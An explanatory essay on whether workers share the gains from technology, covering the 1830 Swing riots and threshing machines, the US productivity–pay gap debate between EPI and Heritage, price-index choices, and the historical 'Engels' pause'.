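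Caprettini and Voth next asked whether threshing machines caused more unrest where labourers had fewer alternatives. They split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, such as Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham, with the dividing line at 74 kilometres.

They also divided parishes by how much common land landowners had enclosed, meaning turned into private fields. Labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep on the commons, and those who lost this income depended more heavily on wages. The draft's appendix gives the results:

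| Parishes | Extra riots per recorded machine | Same figure, adjusted for region |
|---|---|---|
| Far from manufacturing towns | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Near manufacturing towns | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| More land enclosed | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Less land enclosed | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The link between threshing machines and riots was about a third as strong near towns as it was far from them, and about three times as strong where landowners had enclosed more land. This suggests that labourers objected to who gained from the machines rather than to what the machines could do. The machines could do much the same work everywhere, but how much labourers stood to lose varied from parish to parish.

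The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that machines caused riots at all. Soil type predicts where machines were used too poorly within each half of the sample to serve as an instrument, so the figures in the table are simple correlations, which Caprettini and Voth call "suggestive". Newspapers may also have missed more machines in one group of parishes than in the other, which could make the figures differ even if labourers in both groups reacted in the same way.

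The measure of job opportunities is also crude. The researchers chose their manufacturing centres from the 1801 census, almost thirty years before the riots, and included Norwich. Griffin says competition from Yorkshire had nearly put East Anglia's cloth industry out of business by 1816, so a labourer near Norwich may have had no better job prospects than one in remote Wiltshire.

Parishes near manufacturing towns averaged 0.307 riots each, almost the same as the 0.308 in parishes further away. A nearby town seems to have weakened the connection between machines and riots without reducing the number of riots, so labourers there must have had other reasons to protest.

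Aidt and Leon-Ablan provide some independent support for the enclosure result. They found no direct link between enclosure and the number of riots, but found that riots spread more easily into parishes that had enclosed their land. Losing the commons could have made people readier to join a riot, even if it didn't start one. Neither study measured enclosure precisely. Aidt and Leon-Ablan recorded only whether a parish had enclosed land before 1830, while Caprettini and Voth had to apply one figure to all the parishes in a district.

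### Leaving, rioting and thinking it unfair

Even if the split results are right, they show how labourers behaved rather than what they thought. Caprettini and Voth's explanation is that workers near towns could leave. A man who walked to Birmingham to find work took no part in his village's riots, but he might have hated the threshing machine as much as anyone who stayed.

Rioting was also dangerous. The courts hanged 19 people and transported 505 to a penal colony, according to figures Griffin cites. A labourer with a tolerable alternative had good reason to stay at home, whatever he thought of the machine. Objections of principle could therefore produce the same pattern of riots as grievances about income, if people acted on principle only when they had little to lose.

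A job in town reduces the harm to the labourer, but it doesn't make the division of gains fair, because the farmer still keeps whatever the machine saves. A labourer could take the job and still think the farmer had cheated him. To find out whether labourers thought this, a researcher would need evidence of what they believed they were owed, which soil maps and distances to Manchester don't provide.

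Voth draws a lesson about welfare in the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), arguing that societies should let technology raise productivity but "make sure that people don't lose out too much". This is a reasonable inference from the results, though he and Caprettini did not test whether more generous welfare weakened the link between machines and riots. England already had a welfare system in 1830, and it was one of the rioters' grievances. Relief was meagre, and Griffin argues that men felt humiliated by having to ask the parish for it. A labourer might have rejected relief as a substitute for threshing even if it had paid as much.

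Events in north-west Wiltshire come closer to testing whether compensation reduced opposition. Employers and parish authorities there raised wages and poor relief before the riots took hold, and Griffin reports that two other historians, Adrian Randall and Edwina Newman, believe this helped to moderate the protests. This suggests that many labourers there would settle for money.

Labourers had reason to doubt that promised wage rises would last. Once the danger had passed, many farmers and parishes cut wages again. In early December 1830, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex marched to the local magistrates to complain that their parish had already broken its agreement. Breaking the machines had a longer-lasting effect, because replacing them was expensive and farmers who tried it risked arson. In many districts, threshing machines did not return to general use until about 1840. A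 labourer who cared only about his winter wages could therefore reasonably have preferred breaking a machine to relying on a farmer's promise of higher pay.

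## How the gap between productivity and pay is calculated

Farm labourers in 1830 had reason to doubt that farmers would keep paying the wages they promised. Many Americans have a similar doubt about AI, because they think workers got little from the technology of the last few decades. The usual evidence for this belief is the *productivity–pay gap*, the difference between the growth of labour productivity and the growth of a typical worker's real pay. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked, and *real pay* is what a worker's pay can buy. Both are adjusted for price changes.

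American politicians have often cited figures like these. President Obama said that productivity had risen by more than 90% since 1979 while the typical family's income had risen by less than 8%, according to James Sherk's *Workers' Compensation* (2016). Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the federal minimum wage would be $22 an hour instead of $7.25 if it had kept up with productivity since the 1970s, according to Sherk's *Productivity and Compensation* (2013). Sherk wrote both reports for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to argue that the gap is mostly a statistical mistake. If he is right, people who expect the gains from AI to pass them by are relying on a mistaken account of what happened to earlier gains.

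### The Economic Policy Institute's chart

The best-known version of the statistic is the chart in the Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026). The institute (EPI), a think tank with trade-union backing, sets productivity and typical pay at 100 in early 1948 and tracks how much each has grown. Its July 2026 data give these figures:

| | Last quarter of 1979 | First quarter of 2026 | Growth |
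|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 216.8 | 418.8 | 93% |
| Typical worker's real pay | 190.7 | 254.9 | 34% |

Dividing one growth ratio by the other gives the size of the gap:

(418.8 ÷ 216.8) ÷ (254.9 ÷ 190.7) ≈ 1.45

Typical pay would therefore have been about 45% higher in early 2026 if it had kept pace with productivity since 1979. EPI's *The widening productivity-pay gap* uses slightly revised data through the third quarter of 2026, which show that productivity grew 96% and pay grew 33%.

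Typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell after 1979 and did not rise above its 1979 level until the end of 1997, by which time productivity had grown by 22%. Since then, productivity has grown by 58% and pay by 33%.

To measure productivity, EPI starts with official figures for output per hour across the whole economy, including government and nonprofit organisations. It subtracts depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and adjusts the result for consumer prices. To measure pay, it takes the average hourly wage of production and nonsupervisory workers in private firms and adds an estimate of their benefits. This group makes up about 80% of private-sector employees and excludes chief executives and other highly paid managers, so EPI treats the group's average pay as that of a typical worker.

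That average can mislead when the mix of workers changes. In the second quarter of 2020, as the pandemic spread, EPI's pay index jumped by 5%. Many low-paid people had lost their jobs, which raised the average among those still working, even though employers had probably not become more generous.

The pay line is less reliable before 1964, when the official wage series covered only goods-producing industries such as manufacturing and construction. For those years, EPI assumes that pay in other industries grew at the same rate. Sherk points out that goods-producing industries employed less than two-fifths of workers in 1964. This makes it less certain how closely pay followed productivity in the 1950s, but it does not affect the gap since 1979.

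### Splitting the gap into three parts

Productivity can grow faster than typical pay for three reasons, which simple algebra can separate. Workers as a group may receive a smaller share of what the economy produces, the pay of highly paid workers may grow faster than that of typical workers, or the prices households pay may rise faster than the prices of what the economy produces.

Let Y be the money value of the output from an average hour of work, A the average worker's hourly pay and T the typical worker's hourly pay. To remove inflation from these sums, economists divide them by a price index, which they call a *deflator*. An *output price index* follows the prices of what the economy produces, and a *consumer price index* (CPI) follows the prices of what households buy. Then:

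productivity = Y ÷ output prices

typical real pay = T ÷ consumer prices

Dividing the top line by the bottom one gives:

productivity ÷ typical real pay = (Y ÷ T) × (consumer prices ÷ output prices)

Y ÷ T is the same as (Y ÷ A) × (A ÷ T). And A ÷ Y, average pay as a fraction of output, is the *labour share*, so Y ÷ A is 1 divided by the labour share. The full equation is:

**productivity ÷ typical real pay = (1 ÷ labour share) × (average pay ÷ typical pay) × (consumer prices ÷ output prices)**

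This holds by arithmetic in any economy, whatever sets people's pay, provided that pay and output cover the same hours of work. An invented example shows all three parts moving at once:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, in money | $50 | $120 |
| Average hourly pay | $35 | $78 |
| Typical hourly pay | $28 | $52 |
| Output price index | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Consumer price index | 1.00 | 1.60 |
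| Labour share | 70% | 65% |
| Average pay ÷ typical pay | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Productivity, in year 1 prices | $50 | $80 |
| Typical real pay, in year 1 prices | $28 | $32.50 |

Productivity rises by 60% and typical real pay by 16%, so the ratio of productivity to pay becomes 1.38 times what it was (1.60 ÷ 1.16). This 1.38 is the product of three factors: 1.077 (70 ÷ 65) from the fall in the labour share, 1.200 (1.50 ÷ 1.25) from the widening difference between average and typical pay, and 1.067 (1.60 ÷ 1.50) from prices.

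EPI's *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap* does the same with American data from 1979 to 2019. Its typical worker is the *median* worker, who earns more than half of workers and less than the other half.

| Measure | Growth, 1979–2019 | Why it grew less than the measure above |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, adjusted with output prices | 72% | |
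| Productivity, adjusted with consumer prices | 60% | Consumer prices rose faster than output prices |
| Average pay | 48% | The labour share fell |
| Median pay | 16% | Highly paid workers pulled ahead |

Inequality between workers accounts for 62% of the gap, while the labour share and prices account for 19% each. So over those forty years, most of the growth that typical workers missed went to better-paid employees, and much less to owners. This doesn't fit well with the popular view that billionaires take the gains from technology. Since 2000, however, the falling labour share has contributed slightly more to the gap than inequality between workers has.

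EPI's *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* notes that official statistics count executives' profits from stock options as pay, which blurs the line between employees and owners. When a chief executive's options gain value because the share price rises, the profit therefore adds to inequality between workers and raises the labour share. In 2006 these profits equalled about 4% of corporate capital income, enough to shift the split between labour and capital income slightly but not to reverse it.

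Since August 2021 the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) has adjusted both lines in its chart for consumer prices, so the gap no longer has a price component, and using a different index would barely change the ratio between the lines. The *Productivity–Pay Tracker* (2021) explains that the old method had let critics "muddy the waters", and EPI now attributes the whole gap to rising inequality. This is true almost by definition, because without prices the equation leaves only the labour share and inequality between workers. But anything EPI measures inconsistently is also counted as inequality. For example, its productivity line includes the output of government employees and the self-employed, while its pay line leaves out their earnings.

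### Wages and benefits

*Total compensation* is wages plus what employers spend on benefits such as health insurance, pensions and paid leave. A chart that compares productivity with wages alone makes the gap look wider whenever benefits grow faster than wages.

Benefits have grown partly because of how they are taxed. Americans pay income tax on their wages but typically not on health insurance from an employer. A worker who pays 25% tax keeps $750 of a $1,000 raise but receives the full value of $1,000 spent on insurance. Sherk calculates that benefits rose from 13% of compensation in 1973 to 20% in 2012. If an employer spent $40 an hour on a worker in both years, that change alone would cut the worker's wage from $34.80 to $32. A chart of wages would show an 8% loss, though total compensation had not changed.

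EPI agrees that benefits belong in the comparison but thinks they grew too early to explain the gap. By its count, benefits rose from 7.2% of compensation in 1947 to 18.3% in 1979, but only to 19.7% in 2014. The two sets of figures don't fit together well, probably because they are based on different definitions of benefits.

The choice between wages and compensation makes little difference if the comparison starts in 1979. According to EPI, the median wage grew by 0.35% a year from then until 2019 and median compensation by 0.38%, or about 15% and 16% in total. The choice matters more if the comparison starts in 1973, because the median wage fell by almost half a per cent a year between 1973 and 1979, while median compensation rose slightly.

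EPI's measure of pay already includes benefits, so missing benefits do not explain the gap. To include them, EPI multiplies the typical worker's wage by the ratio of compensation to wages in the whole economy. It adjusts spending on health insurance for the price of health care, so that a higher premium for the same treatment does not count as a raise. The method's weakness is that it assumes typical workers' benefits have grown as fast as everyone else's. If they have grown more slowly, EPI overstates typical pay and the true gap is larger.

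### Gross and net output

Some output only replaces what has worn out, so it can't go to pay or profit. *Net* output is *gross* output minus this replacement. The difference between them has grown because businesses now rely more on computers and software, which they have to replace every few years, whereas a factory can last for decades. Sherk estimates that business equipment and software lost about 14% of their value each year in the early 1970s and 17% by the early 2000s.

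At the annual rates EPI reports, gross productivity grew by about 86% between 1979 and 2019, and net productivity by 72%. A chart of gross productivity would therefore include 14 percentage points of growth that could not have gone to pay. EPI and Heritage both use net output in their main comparisons, so the choice between gross and net output does not explain their disagreement.

### How Heritage makes the gap disappear

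Sherk finds that productivity rose 81% and average compensation rose 78% between 1973 and 2014. EPI finds that, over the same years, productivity rose 72% and the compensation of production and nonsupervisory workers rose 9%. EPI's figures cover the whole economy, while Sherk's cover only nonfarm businesses and so leave out government, where measured productivity grows slowly.

Sherk first applies EPI's approach to these businesses and then changes one choice at a time:

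| Change to the method | Productivity growth | Pay growth |
|---|---|---|
| EPI's approach | 91% | 10% |
| Count all employees, and include bonuses and stock options | 91% | 47% |
| Leave the self-employed out of productivity | 81% | 47% |
| Use a different consumer price index for pay | 81% | 62% |
| Use output prices for pay | 81% | 78% |

The workers and payments that Sherk counts account for 45% of the original gap, price indexes for 39% and the self-employed for 13%.

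His case for leaving out the self-employed is reasonable. EPI's approach counts what a restaurant owner, for example, produces but not what the owner earns, and those earnings are hard to divide into pay for work and profit. Self-employed people's share of output in these businesses has grown by almost a third since 1973, so the mismatch has grown too.

The decision to count all employees matters most for judging whether ordinary workers shared in the gains. EPI gives the example of a firm with five workers who each earn $50,000. The firm's income doubles from $250,000 to $500,000, and one worker's pay rises to $300,000 while the other four get no raise. Average pay doubles along with the firm's income.

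Sherk sets two of the equation's three parts to one. He compares productivity with average pay, which removes inequality between workers, and he uses output prices for both lines, which removes the difference in prices. This leaves only the labour share, which by his figures was 70.0% in 1973 and 70.9% in 2008, and then fell by about two percentage points. His finding that productivity and pay grew almost equally therefore means that the labour share hardly changed. Employees as a group kept roughly the same fraction of what these businesses produced, but this does not show how a typical employee's pay changed.

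EPI's *Connecting the dots on the divergence between pay and productivity* objects in this way that using average compensation "sets aside the main driver of the gap". Sherk himself accepts that many workers fell behind. He cites official figures on the earnings of households without children or elderly members since 1979, a period in which productivity rose by 58%. Earnings grew by 58% in the bottom fifth of these households and 69% in the top fifth, but by only 20%, 18% and 32% in the three fifths between, well behind productivity. These are yearly earnings, so they also depend on how many hours people worked.

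Sherk's better objection to EPI's choice of workers is that many employers leave out salaried staff when they report the pay of "production and nonsupervisory" workers, as government researchers found. This makes the group less typical than it sounds. Median compensation doesn't depend on how employers interpret that category, because it comes from a survey of households. According to EPI, it also grew by only 9% between 1973 and 2014, so bad reporting by employers can't be the main reason for the gap.

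Once Heritage and EPI look at the same workers, they disagree about why typical workers' pay fell behind. Sherk argues that competition forces employers to pay people roughly what their work is worth, because rivals will hire away anyone who is underpaid. On this view, typical workers fell behind because their productivity grew slowly. Computers took over many tasks of secretaries and assembly workers, for example, while raising the value of people who could use the new technology. EPI blames governments for weakening workers' bargaining power by tolerating high unemployment, letting the minimum wage lag and failing to protect unions from hostile employers.

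Nobody can directly measure how much a typical worker's productivity has grown. EPI points out that 45% of low-wage workers had attended college in 2014, up from 25% in 1979, and that cashiers now have scanners and builders have prefabricated materials. These changes make it hard to believe that typical workers became only 9% more productive, though more schooling doesn't prove that they produce more.

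The cause affects which remedy would work, but it matters less in deciding whether people have grounds to object to how the gains are shared. If Sherk is right that computers made secretaries' work less valuable while the gains went to others, that explanation gives secretaries no obvious reason to feel better about AI.

### Whether extra productivity still raises pay

The gap can widen even when productivity growth helps typical workers. Suppose their pay always grows by one percentage point less than productivity. Pay then stays flat when productivity grows by 1% and rises by 2% when productivity grows by 3%. The gap widens every year, but each extra percentage point of productivity growth adds a full point to pay growth.

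*Productivity and Pay in the US and Canada* (Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers, 2021) distinguishes *divergence* from *delinkage*. Divergence, which EPI's chart measures, means that the levels of productivity and pay have moved apart. Delinkage means that faster productivity growth no longer brings faster pay growth, other things being equal.

Stansbury and Summers (2017), in *Productivity and Pay*, tested for delinkage by checking whether American pay grew faster in periods when productivity did. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding others fixed:

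pay growth = a + b × productivity growth + the effect of unemployment

If b is 1, an extra percentage point of productivity growth goes with an extra point of pay growth, and if b is 0, it goes with none. The constant a is the growth in pay that the other terms do not explain. Stansbury and Summers averaged growth over three years because employers may take time to notice a rise in productivity and adjust pay. They included unemployment because workers have less bargaining power when it is high, and because firms may lay off their least productive workers in a slump, which would raise measured productivity.

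For 1975 to 2015 they found:

| Whose pay | Estimate of b |
|---|---|
| Average worker | 0.74 |
| Median worker | 0.73 |
| Production and nonsupervisory workers | 0.53 |

All three estimates are clearly above zero, so pay was still linked to productivity during the decades in which the gap opened. The data are consistent with a one-for-one link for the median worker, but point to a partial link for production and nonsupervisory workers. Stansbury and Summers could not explain this difference, since the pay of both groups grew by about the same amount overall.

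The estimates are less precise than they look because the 41 three-year averages overlap and contain only about 14 separate three-year periods. For production and nonsupervisory workers, the margin of error runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The link was also weaker for some low-paid workers. When Stansbury and Summers used wages without benefits, they found no statistically clear link for workers a tenth or three-tenths of the way up the pay range.

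They also tested whether technology itself had caused the gap. If it had, the gap should have widened fastest when productivity was growing fastest. But during the boom from 1996 to 2003, when productivity grew by 2.3% a year, the labour share rose, and average pay pulled away from median pay more slowly than in the years before or after. This is evidence against blaming computers alone, though a technology could take longer to affect pay than the test allows. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the paper, accepts the finding for the past but warns that the past may be a poor guide to the future.

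### EPI's reply

EPI responded to an earlier draft of the paper in *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings*. The draft put b at 0.6 for production and nonsupervisory workers both before 1973, when their pay kept up with productivity, and after 1975, when it did not. This seemed to conflict with EPI's earlier claim that the link between productivity and pay was broken.

EPI answered that b measures the effect of productivity on pay when other factors stay the same, and that those factors had changed. Unemployment averaged 1.8 percentage points higher from 1975 to 2014 than from 1950 to 1973. The draft had included only changes in unemployment, so a long period of steady high unemployment would not have affected its results. When EPI added the level of unemployment, it found that high unemployment went with slower pay growth, and b for the later period fell to 0.5.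 The constant was 2.5% a year in the earlier period and about zero in the later one, which meant that something other than productivity and unemployment had been raising pay before 1973 and had then stopped.

Stansbury and Summers included the level of unemployment in their December 2017 version, and their estimate of 0.53 is close to EPI's. The two sides therefore largely agree on that number.

More damagingly, EPI also found that when it left out the late 1990s, b fell to 0.3 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Those years combined fast productivity growth, low unemployment and rising pay. Removing them is a harsh test, because a regression needs periods of fast growth to compare with slow ones. But if the result depends so heavily on one boom, it is hard to be sure that productivity growth, rather than low unemployment, raised pay.

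### How both can be right

Pay can respond to productivity and still fall far behind it, as the figures for production and nonsupervisory workers show. Between 1973 and 2016, productivity grew by about 1.3% a year. If b was 0.53, this added about 0.7 percentage points a year to their pay growth. Their pay actually grew by less than 0.3% a year, so other influences must have reduced its growth by more than 0.4 points. Stansbury and Summers emphasise the 0.7 points that productivity added, while EPI emphasises the loss from other influences.

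Stansbury and Summers also estimate how much each problem cost the median worker. If average and median pay had grown at the same rate since 1973, median pay in 2016 would have been about 33% higher. A stable labour share would have added 4% to 8%. If productivity had kept growing as fast as it did before 1973, median pay would have been about 41% higher. Slow productivity growth may therefore have cost typical workers as much as unequal growth did, though the 41% depends on the estimate of b being right.

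These results are evidence against the claim that typical workers get nothing from higher productivity. If AI raised productivity growth by one percentage point and the past pattern held, the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers would grow about half a point faster. The gap between productivity and their pay would also widen faster, because pay growth would rise by only about half as much as productivity growth. These workers could therefore gain from AI and still object to how little of the gain they received.

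In its reply, EPI assumed that productivity would grow by at least 1.5% a year over the next 15 years. If unemployment averaged 6.5% and workers' organisation didn't change, it expected most workers' wages to grow by only about 0.2% a year. With unemployment below 5%, more union contracts and higher minimum wages, it thought pay and productivity could move much closer together. Unemployment averaged less than 4% in 2018 and 2019. Since the prediction, pay has followed productivity more closely but has still grown more slowly. EPI's data show productivity growing by 15% and typical pay by 9% from the end of 2017 to early 2026, compared with 67% and 22% between 1979 and 2017.

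## How the choice of price index changes the answer

Economists usually adjust pay for consumer prices, to measure what workers can buy, and output for producers' prices, to measure how much firms have produced. When consumer prices rise faster than producers' prices, pay can appear to fall behind productivity even if employers pay out the same share of their revenue. Sherk's last step in closing the gap was to adjust pay for producers' prices instead of consumer prices. This raised his figure for pay growth from 62% to 78% without any change in the dollar amounts workers earned.

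### Why consumer and output prices diverge

The CPI and the output index cover many of the same goods, but the CPI also includes the imports that families buy, and the output index also includes exports and the equipment that businesses make for one another.

In *The compensation-productivity gap*, Fleck, Glaser and Sprague (2011) trace part of the divergence to computers. Since the 1990s, computers have made up a larger share of what American businesses produce than of what households buy, so their falling prices held down output prices more than consumer prices.

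An invented computer factory shows what this does to the figures:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers made per worker per day | 1 | 10 |
| Price of a computer | $1,000 | $100 |
| Sales per worker per day | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Daily pay | $200 | $200 |
| Consumer price index | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Daily pay, in year 1 consumer prices | $200 | $160 |
| Daily pay, in computers | 0.2 | 2 |

Each worker makes ten times as many computers, and a day's pay would buy ten times as many. But the workers mostly need food and housing, and their $200 now buys a fifth less of these than before. The gain has gone to people who buy computers, who get ten for the old price of one. The owner has not kept the difference, because pay is still 20% of sales.

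These workers would be right to say that they produce far more and can afford less, a claim that should be checked with consumer prices. Checking whether the owner is keeping a growing share of what they produce requires the price of what the factory sells, and by that measure the owner is not.

### Computers, cars and hospitals

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the agency that publishes official American figures on productivity and consumer prices, made this comparison for 183 industries in *Understanding the labor productivity and compensation gap* (2017). It measured hourly pay, including benefits, from 1987 to 2015 and adjusted it once for consumer prices and once for each industry's own prices. Five of the industries give a sense of the range:

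| Industry | Productivity growth per year | Pay growth per year, consumer prices | Pay growth per year, industry's own prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 16.0% | −3.4% | 14.0% |
| Semiconductors | 13.2% | 0.3% | 12.2% |
| Software publishing | 11.6% | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.6% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Hospitals | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Computer manufacturing is the most extreme case. Compounded over 28 years, its figures imply that an hour's pay would buy about 60% less of what households consume but about 39 times as much computer. Much of the 39-fold increase reflects better machines, because statisticians record a fall in price when computers get faster but sell for the same amount.

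The 3.4% fall is suspiciously large. Consumer prices rose by roughly 2.6% a year over the period, so hourly pay would have had to fall even before adjusting for inflation. Semiconductors are a safer example. Workers in that industry could buy slightly more with their pay each year, but their pay still fell almost 13 points a year behind productivity when BLS adjusted it using consumer prices. The gap was only one point a year when BLS used the semiconductor industry's own prices.

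One or two points a year add up, though. Measured in the industry's own prices, pay in computer manufacturing grew 39-fold while productivity grew 64-fold, so workers' share of the industry's revenue fell by almost 40%. That share did not necessarily go to the owners, because BLS measures an industry's labour share against all its revenue, including the part it spends on parts and services from other firms. A computer maker that stops making its own circuit boards and buys them from abroad will have a lower labour share even if its profits stay the same.

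Hospital prices, by contrast, rose faster than consumer prices, so hospital workers' purchasing power grew by 1.5% a year while productivity grew by only 0.5%. Restaurant workers also did better by this measure than semiconductor workers. Their purchasing power grew by 1.1% a year, while productivity in restaurants grew by 0.5%.

Productivity grew faster than pay in 83% of the 183 industries when BLS adjusted pay for consumer prices. Switching to the industry's own prices narrowed the gap in 87% of those industries but did not always close it, and the labour share still fell in 77% of all 183. (The study's closing paragraph gives this last figure as 83%, which looks like a slip.) In the median industry, prices and the labour share each widened the gap by 0.6% a year. Prices mattered most in the industries with the fastest productivity growth, and the labour share mattered more in most of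 the others.

BLS offers three possible reasons for the falling labour share, without choosing between them: work moving abroad, machines replacing workers, and equipment such as software that wears out or goes out of date sooner.

### The American economy since 1947

The same method works for nonfarm business as a whole, which is about three-quarters of the American economy. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap* gives this split, in percentage points a year:

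| Period | How far pay growth fell behind productivity growth | Due to prices | Due to the labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1973–1990 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 1990–2000 | 0.68 | 0.77 | −0.08 |
| 2000–2015 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Prices account for about 90% of the gap that opened between 1973 and 1990. In the 1990s they account for more than all of it, because the labour share rose slightly. After 2000 the labour share accounts for 56%. The complaint that employers were keeping a growing part of what workers as a group produced would have been mostly wrong in 1995 but much better supported in 2010.

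These figures describe average pay, so they leave out the growing difference in pay between highly paid and typical workers, which made up most of EPI's gap. A secretary in 1995 could have fallen well behind even though average pay kept up.

The finding for 2000–2015 also depends on an assumption about the self-employed. Their income mixes pay with profit, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees. *Estimating the U.S. labor share* (2017), a BLS article by Giandrea and Sprague, cites Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, who attribute about a third of the measured fall in the labour share to this assumption. Taking a third off the labour share's 0.63 leaves 0.42, less than the 0.49 due to prices. The labour share would still have fallen much faster than before, but its fall would no longer explain most of the gap.

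### Two indexes of consumer prices

Economists who agree to use consumer prices still have to choose an index. The CPI covers what urban households buy with their own money. The main alternative is the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes. It also covers what others buy on a household's behalf, such as treatment that an employer's health insurance or the government's Medicare programme pays for. The PCE index therefore gives more weight to medical care and less to housing than the CPI does.

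The PCE index also responds faster when people change what they buy. If beef becomes expensive and families switch to chicken, the index soon gives beef less weight. Partly for this reason, it has usually risen more slowly than the CPI, by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Over 40 years, that adds up to a gap of about 13%. If a worker's real pay grew by 20% over that period when adjusted using the CPI, it grew by about 35% when adjusted using the PCE index.

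The better index depends on which kind of pay is being measured. A study of total compensation counts health insurance as pay, so an index that includes the price of the care the insurance buys suits it better. The CPI is a better fit for take-home pay. To compare pay with productivity, BLS uses a version of the CPI that applies its newer methods to the years since 1978, which removes some of the difference between the two indexes. Unlike an output index, both track the prices of things households consume, so neither can establish whether employers are paying workers a smaller share of the value of what they sell.

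### Engels' pause

Historians of the Industrial Revolution have had a similar argument about prices. In 1845 Friedrich Engels argued that English industrialists were growing rich on their workers' misery. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names the period from 1780 to 1840 after him, and estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% in those years while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

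The Luddites and the Swing rioters both lived during the pause. Allen thinks the pause was part of how the economy grew. New machines and growing cities needed capital, and this demand raised profits. Owners saved and invested part of those profits, and by the middle of the century they had built up enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts notes that Frey and others now treat the pause as a warning about AI. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he says both of the well-known figures are wrong. Allen's own method gives 39% growth in output per worker, not 46%. The 12% figure for real wage growth comes from Charles Feinstein's cost-of-living index, but the revised index that Allen actually used gives 18%.

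Other historians' figures for workers' pay differ much more than that:

| Source of the estimate | Growth in real pay, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein's wages and consumer prices | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages, Allen's consumer prices | 18% |
| Clark's wages and consumer prices | 46.5% |

Feinstein's estimates imply that pay grew less than a third as fast as output per worker, while Gregory Clark's imply that it grew faster than output, leaving no overall lag to explain. Prices don't account for the whole difference, because Clark also used different wages, including the long record of builders' pay in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (Clark 2005). But Allen attributes Clark's new conclusions about real wages mainly to the price index Clark used.

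In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen compared the two price indexes series by series. He found that some of Clark's series were better than Feinstein's and many were worse, and that an index combining the best of both was much closer to Feinstein's. He adds that real wages pause even with Clark's index, though less dramatically. Allen's comparison is a good reason to prefer the lower estimates of purchasing power. Crafts, who disagrees with Allen about much else, also keeps Allen's index.

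In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein (1998) reached an even bleaker conclusion about families. After allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, he found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

### Whether the owners took the workers' share

All the estimates in the table concern what workers could buy. Engels also accused the industrialists of taking the gains, and checking that requires output prices. Allen did not have a yearly index of them. Crafts did, because Stephen Broadberry and colleagues had published one in 2015, and he used it on the same money wages:

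| Measure | Growth, 1770–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | 43.9% |
| Pay, adjusted for the cost of living | 27.1% |
| Pay, adjusted for output prices | 39.8% |

With output prices, most of the gap disappears. The effect on the labour share is easy to work out. Crafts puts it at 61.0% of national income in 1770, and it changes in proportion to pay divided by output per worker:

61.0% × (1.398 ÷ 1.439) ≈ 59%

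Putting the cost-of-living figure into the same formula gives about 54%. Using consumer prices where output prices belong would therefore make a loss of less than two percentage points look like a loss of seven. If the comparison starts in 1780 instead of 1770, in Crafts's figures pay measured in output prices grows slightly faster than output per worker, so the labour share rises.

The two price indexes diverged largely because of foreign trade. Cotton cloth and other British exports were becoming much cheaper, which lowered output prices, but British workers spent their wages on a different set of goods. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports Britain could get for a given quantity of exports fell by 44%.

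Allen anticipated this objection and also calculated the labour share using money values, which need no price index. He still found a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. The dispute is therefore also about how much money the British economy earned in those years, and Crafts had newer estimates of that. Crafts also cites later work by Allen, based on tables compiled at the time of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned. That work puts the labour share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846, which is hard to reconcile with a pause in which capitalists took a growing part of the national income from workers.

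Capitalists took a growing share of income from landowners. By Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, while land rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. The new fortunes that weavers saw being made around them were real, though they came mostly at the expense of the gentry.

Crafts attributes the slow growth in what workers could buy partly to technology that was slow to raise productivity. Even steam engines added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. The population was also growing by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that he thinks the older economy could have absorbed without a fall in wages. He estimates that, on past patterns, this population growth should have cut real wages by about a quarter, but they rose by nearly 12%. So workers on average may have been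 better off with the new machines than without them, though they had no way to see this at the time.

### Whether lower prices passed on the gains

ITIF's case against Engels rests partly on the argument that competition turns the savings from machinery into lower prices, which leaves owners with no lasting surplus.

Prices fell in the industries that mechanised, and American computers show this even more clearly than British cotton. But profits also rose. Crafts estimates that the return on capital in Britain went from 9.8% in 1770 to 16.9% in 1860, and Allen estimates that it was over 20% in the middle of the century. Competition can push down a cotton firm's profits while strong demand for capital keeps returns high across the country, so ITIF is right that prices fell but not that owners gained little.

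Much of the benefit of cheap cotton went to customers abroad rather than to British workers. In Britain, a family that spent most of its money on food gained little from cheaper clothes. Allen mentions that harvest failures and war raised food prices early in the century, and that the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. He doubts that these were the main reason for the pause.

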